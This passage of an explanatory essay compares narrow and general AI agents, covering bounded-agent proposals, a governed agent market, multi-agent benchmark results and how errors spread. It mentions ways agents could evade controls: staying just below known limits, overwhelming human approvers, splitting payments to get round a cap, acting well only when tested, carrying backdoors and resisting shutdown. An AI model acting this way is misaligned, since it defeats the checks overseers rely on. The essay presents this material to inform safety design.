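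| What the developer limits | How | In the plumbing firm's office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Restrict access to data, filter inputs | The scheduling model sees addresses but not bank details |
| Actions | Restrict tools and permissions | Only the payment program can move money |
| Memory | Shorten the context, delete old records | The email reader keeps nothing after filling in the form |
| Planning and computation | Set a budget for each task | The parts model gets a few seconds per job |
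| Goals | Assign one narrow task, penalise side effects | The scheduling model tries only to reduce travel time |

Each narrow model also has an interface that specifies what it accepts and returns, which tools and data it can use, and what records it must keep. If the wrong boiler valve arrives, the firm can check the form, the schedule and the order to find the first one with a mistake. It can then replace the model that produced it and test the new one on its own. A general agent's log might record the wrong order but not where the reasoning went wrong.

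Interfaces can also separate permissions that are dangerous in combination. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted outside communication, a combination known as the "lethal trifecta". The plumbing firm's general agent has all three. Hyland and colleagues accept that a bounded system will be less generally capable for the same amount of computation, but think the trade-off is worthwhile.

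### Why would a narrow model struggle to pursue a hidden goal?

To pursue a hidden goal for weeks while appearing to do its job, a model would have to recognise when people were checking it, plan many steps ahead, store the plan between tasks and get access to something useful. The van's lane-keeping network converts camera images into steering corrections. It can do none of these things, and it has no access to a bank account or an email program.

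Drexler also argues that even a highly intelligent system could lack a motive to resist shutdown. Many researchers worry that an AI system with almost any long-term goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Drexler points out that this reasoning depends on goals with no definite limit in scope or time. A translation task ends when the document is finished, and surviving beyond that point doesn't improve the translation.

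These arguments rest on how such systems work, and neither Drexler nor Hyland and colleagues test them experimentally. They also don't cover backdoors, which need only a trigger and no plan or memory, so a narrow model can carry one as easily as a general model can. Hyland and colleagues also warn that limiting planning can itself cause harm, because an agent with little foresight may follow a disastrous short-sighted policy if someone gives it a long task.

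### What if the group is the general agent?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case that using limited agents doesn't remove the danger. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this a "patchwork AGI".

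In one example, four agents produce a financial report together. The first divides up the work, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. Safety-testing each agent separately would correctly show that none of them could produce the report alone. Similarly, a group of models could have a dangerous ability that tests of each model would not detect.

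Such a group could form without anyone designing it, because shared protocols already let agents use outside tools and pass work to each other. Agents could also hire people for steps they can't do. The group's abilities might grow slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. Without a single system to test, people might not notice that the group had become generally capable. This matters for embedded models because a phone assistant, a business program and a supplier's ordering agent may come from three companies, each of which has tested only its own product.

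### A market with rules for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that agents trade services in a controlled market. An agent would first have to pass safety tests and register an identity tied to its legal owner. It would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and data it could use. For high-stakes work, it would have to put down a deposit. A tamper-proof log would record its actions, and an independent AI judge could check whether its work met the contract. An agent that behaved maliciously or negligently would lose its deposit and its reputation.

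Other rules would apply to the whole market. Agents would reach the outside world only through monitored gateways, and people would approve important actions. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly. Monitors would look for groups of agents that were becoming unusually capable or collecting too much computing power. Insurers and regulators outside the market would add their own checks.

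Tomašev and colleagues identify several weak points in their own proposal:

- The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every permitted channel could let harm out.
- Agents could overwhelm the people who approve their actions. If 10,000 agents each requested one approval an hour and each check took a minute, the market would need about 167 reviewers on duty at all times.
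- Safety checks cost time and computation, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Certificates might help if customers paid more for certified agents, but it is hard to estimate the risk of a complex task in advance.
- Agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Hidden and changing limits would make this harder.
- Someone has to run the registry and the circuit breakers. A company, a government or the agents themselves could capture these controls and use them for their own ends.

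The proposal also relies on its layers of defence mostly failing for different reasons. If an agent, its judge and the market's monitor all derived from one base model, they might share a blind spot. Another problem is that embedded models already work outside any such market. The employee with the receipt sorter could connect it to other programs without registering it anywhere.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. They therefore agree with Hyland and colleagues on much of the remedy and differ mainly in emphasis. Hyland and colleagues present limited agents as a route to safety, while Tomašev and colleagues warn that dangerous groups may form without anyone planning them.

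### Are a few providers easier to inspect?

Inspectors have less to do if a few companies provide most AI. Tomašev and colleagues note that when a single institution builds a general system, it can in principle measure the system's abilities, study its alignment and add safeguards before release. Suppose an inspection takes a team four weeks. One team could inspect five developers in 20 weeks, but would need more than 150 years to inspect 2,000 product makers. Even if each developer took ten times as long, the team could inspect all five in about four years.

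With a few general agents, a failure or abuse at one provider can affect everyone who depends on it. Hyland and colleagues argue that a large general system puts ability, data, tools and authority under one point of control. This increases the harm that could follow if someone breaks in, takes control of the company or changes its policy without consulting anyone. Dividing control among separate owners would make power easier to contest, but wouldn't remove political risk.

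Many products can depend on the same provider. If 2,000 companies rent one hosted model, regulators have 2,000 products to inspect, and the provider can still disable them all. Someone who wants to spread out power should therefore count the companies that control the base models, hosting and updates, as well as the products.

### Do cheap models stay narrow?

There is little direct evidence on whether cheap models will remain narrow, but indirect evidence suggests many won't. Many embedded models are already general, and models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed the most capable models by about a year or less. Distillation, pruning and quantization are also designed to preserve a model's abilities while making it cheaper, so they are poor tools for removing dangerous abilities.

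Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier models become much cheaper. That price difference would keep specialised models in use, but many of them could still be built on general models. Hyland and colleagues leave open whether it is more practical to build a bounded agent from scratch or to restrict a general one. They also don't know whether an agent with limited planning could compensate with its other resources.

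Limits on access are more dependable for now. If an ordinary program refuses payments above £500, the limit still applies after an update makes the model more capable. The model might find a way round it, such as splitting a large payment into small ones, so the program should also limit the daily total.

### Does the coordinator become a general agent?

When narrow models share a large job, a coordinator, whether a person or a program, has to divide the work and combine the results. If a highly capable coordinator can see all the data and use all the tools, it brings back the risks that dividing the work was supposed to avoid. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting coordinators to assigning work, having several independent coordinators check each other, and referring important decisions to people.

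Experiments show why companies might nevertheless want a powerful coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimated from agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures caused. On this measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. However, teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. The teams whose members worked separately were also a weak baseline, because the program that joined their answers didn't compare them or take a vote.

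In the home-automation study, the setup that saved money without lowering the success rate still used the hosted model for planning, the work closest to coordination. The plumbing firm could do without a hosted planner because its office jobs follow a fixed order that an ordinary program can manage. Open-ended research has no fixed order, so its coordinator needs broader knowledge and more freedom.

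### Does competition favour generality?

If one general agent does better work for the same money, companies will be reluctant to split it into parts. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and matched the computing budgets. This table shows changes relative to the single agent's average score.

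| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. Financial analysis divides easily, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although any agent could do both instantly. The team used much of its budget on messages.

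Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though the best kind of team was an exception on office tasks. If the pattern holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, though people will also give them harder ones. The software and command-line results are less certain, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

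Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain part of the disadvantage with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team's members write from it. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

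Here *I* measures how much information one thing gives about another. A single agent that used its material perfectly would therefore do at least as well as a team that relied on messages. But real models can lose track of long or cluttered material, in which case a team that filters it well may catch up.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts, giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens (the text a model generates while reasoning). With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents scored 29.0% and the best kind of team 37.0%. At every higher limit, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 tokens, for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%.

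The loss of information that makes a team of models less accurate can also make it safer. The plumbing firm's scheduling model can't reveal bank details it never received, but it also can't delay a visit because the customer has an unpaid bill.

Many apparent advantages of teams of models come from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single model's one attempt and the study also tested the single model with repeated attempts, for example by taking a majority vote of its answers. In 53 of them, the team no longer beat the single model once it had repeated attempts. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points below single models that had repeated attempts or a matched budget. In one study, a single attempt scored 67.0%, a debate between five agents scored 71.5%, and a simple vote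 among five answers scored 74.7%.

Discussion can also persuade agents to abandon correct answers. Suppose each round corrects a share *a* of the agents that are wrong and misleads a share *b* of those that are right. If these shares stay constant, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy moves towards:

a ÷ (a + b)

If 30% of wrong agents switch to the right answer in each round and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong one, accuracy approaches 75%. A team that starts at 60% therefore improves, while one that starts at 90% gets worse. This may be one reason teams help capable models less.

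A fair comparison also requires equally careful prompts. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave each method the same maximum budget for automatic prompt improvement. Better prompts alone raised a single call's validation accuracy on programming problems from 20% to 82%. Methods that used several calls gained at most 4.6 points on average over single calls with optimised prompts in any of three subjects, while using about two to four times as many tokens as a plain call. The gains showed no sign of growing with difficulty, but they varied widely between models.

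These experiments mostly tested general models working together, and they measured ability and cost, not safety. They are therefore good evidence that adding agents does not reliably improve results, but weak evidence against using cheap specialists for routine work. Competition could well favour a mix where small models do most of the work and a general model handles the difficult parts.

### Can the parts predict the whole?

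Testing every part is much more useful if the results predict how the whole system will behave. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do for errors that pass from one agent to another. They ran the same task with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They then combined these measurements according to which agents sent messages to which.

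For three agents in a row, a simplified version of the calculation is:

final error = planted error × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each *r* is the factor by which an agent multiplies an error before passing it on. If the first agent halves the error, the second increases it by a fifth and the third halves it again, 30% of the original error reaches the final answer (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5). The full method distinguishes four types of error, allows one type to cause another, and adds the contributions when an agent receives messages from several others.

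Across six team designs, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 means every case is in the right order. A regression that predicted the effects directly, without following the errors from agent to agent, reached 0.47. The method also identified which agent to repair, and adding retrieved documents at that agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

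This is encouraging for a system like the plumbing firm's divided office, where the designer knows every connection. But Yu and colleagues measured how strongly a system reacts to a planted error, not how likely it is to fail. Their method also requires knowing which agents exchange messages, and agents in an open market could choose new partners at any time.

Kim and colleagues' statistical model correctly predicted the best design in 87% of new configurations but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. A company could use such a model to choose a design but would still have to test the finished system.

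Deliberate misuse is harder to predict from tests of individual models. Someone could ask a careful, capable model for the difficult but innocent-looking steps of an attack, and an unrestricted small model for the rest. Both models might pass their safety tests, and neither would receive the whole request. Hyland and colleagues therefore want tests and guardrails for groups of agents as well as individual ones.

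### How the alignment problem differs

Much of the difficulty with a narrow model is specifying its task. "Stay in the lane" doesn't specify what a car should do when roadworks have covered the markings. The developer then has to test the model in enough conditions and maintain it as roads, cameras and software change. This is familiar engineering, but thousands of products can require thousands of specifications and test sets, and someone has to keep paying for the work.

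A general agent needs all of this too, but its developer also has to consider whether it has aims that ordinary tests don't reveal. The detection rule for rare faults assumes that a fault is as likely to appear in a test as in use. An agent that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would break that assumption, and a longer test wouldn't help. Long-range planning makes harmful aims even harder to detect, because each step of a harmful plan can look reasonable on its own.

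The developer therefore needs other kinds of evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or the model's internal activity. Tomašev and colleagues consider such evidence useful but not yet good enough to replace thorough behavioural tests.

A general model inside a narrow product can have both sets of problems. The maker of an invoicing program can specify what a good reply to a customer looks like and test thousands of drafts. But the maker rents the model, so it can't examine the weights for hidden aims and has to rely on the developer to do that.
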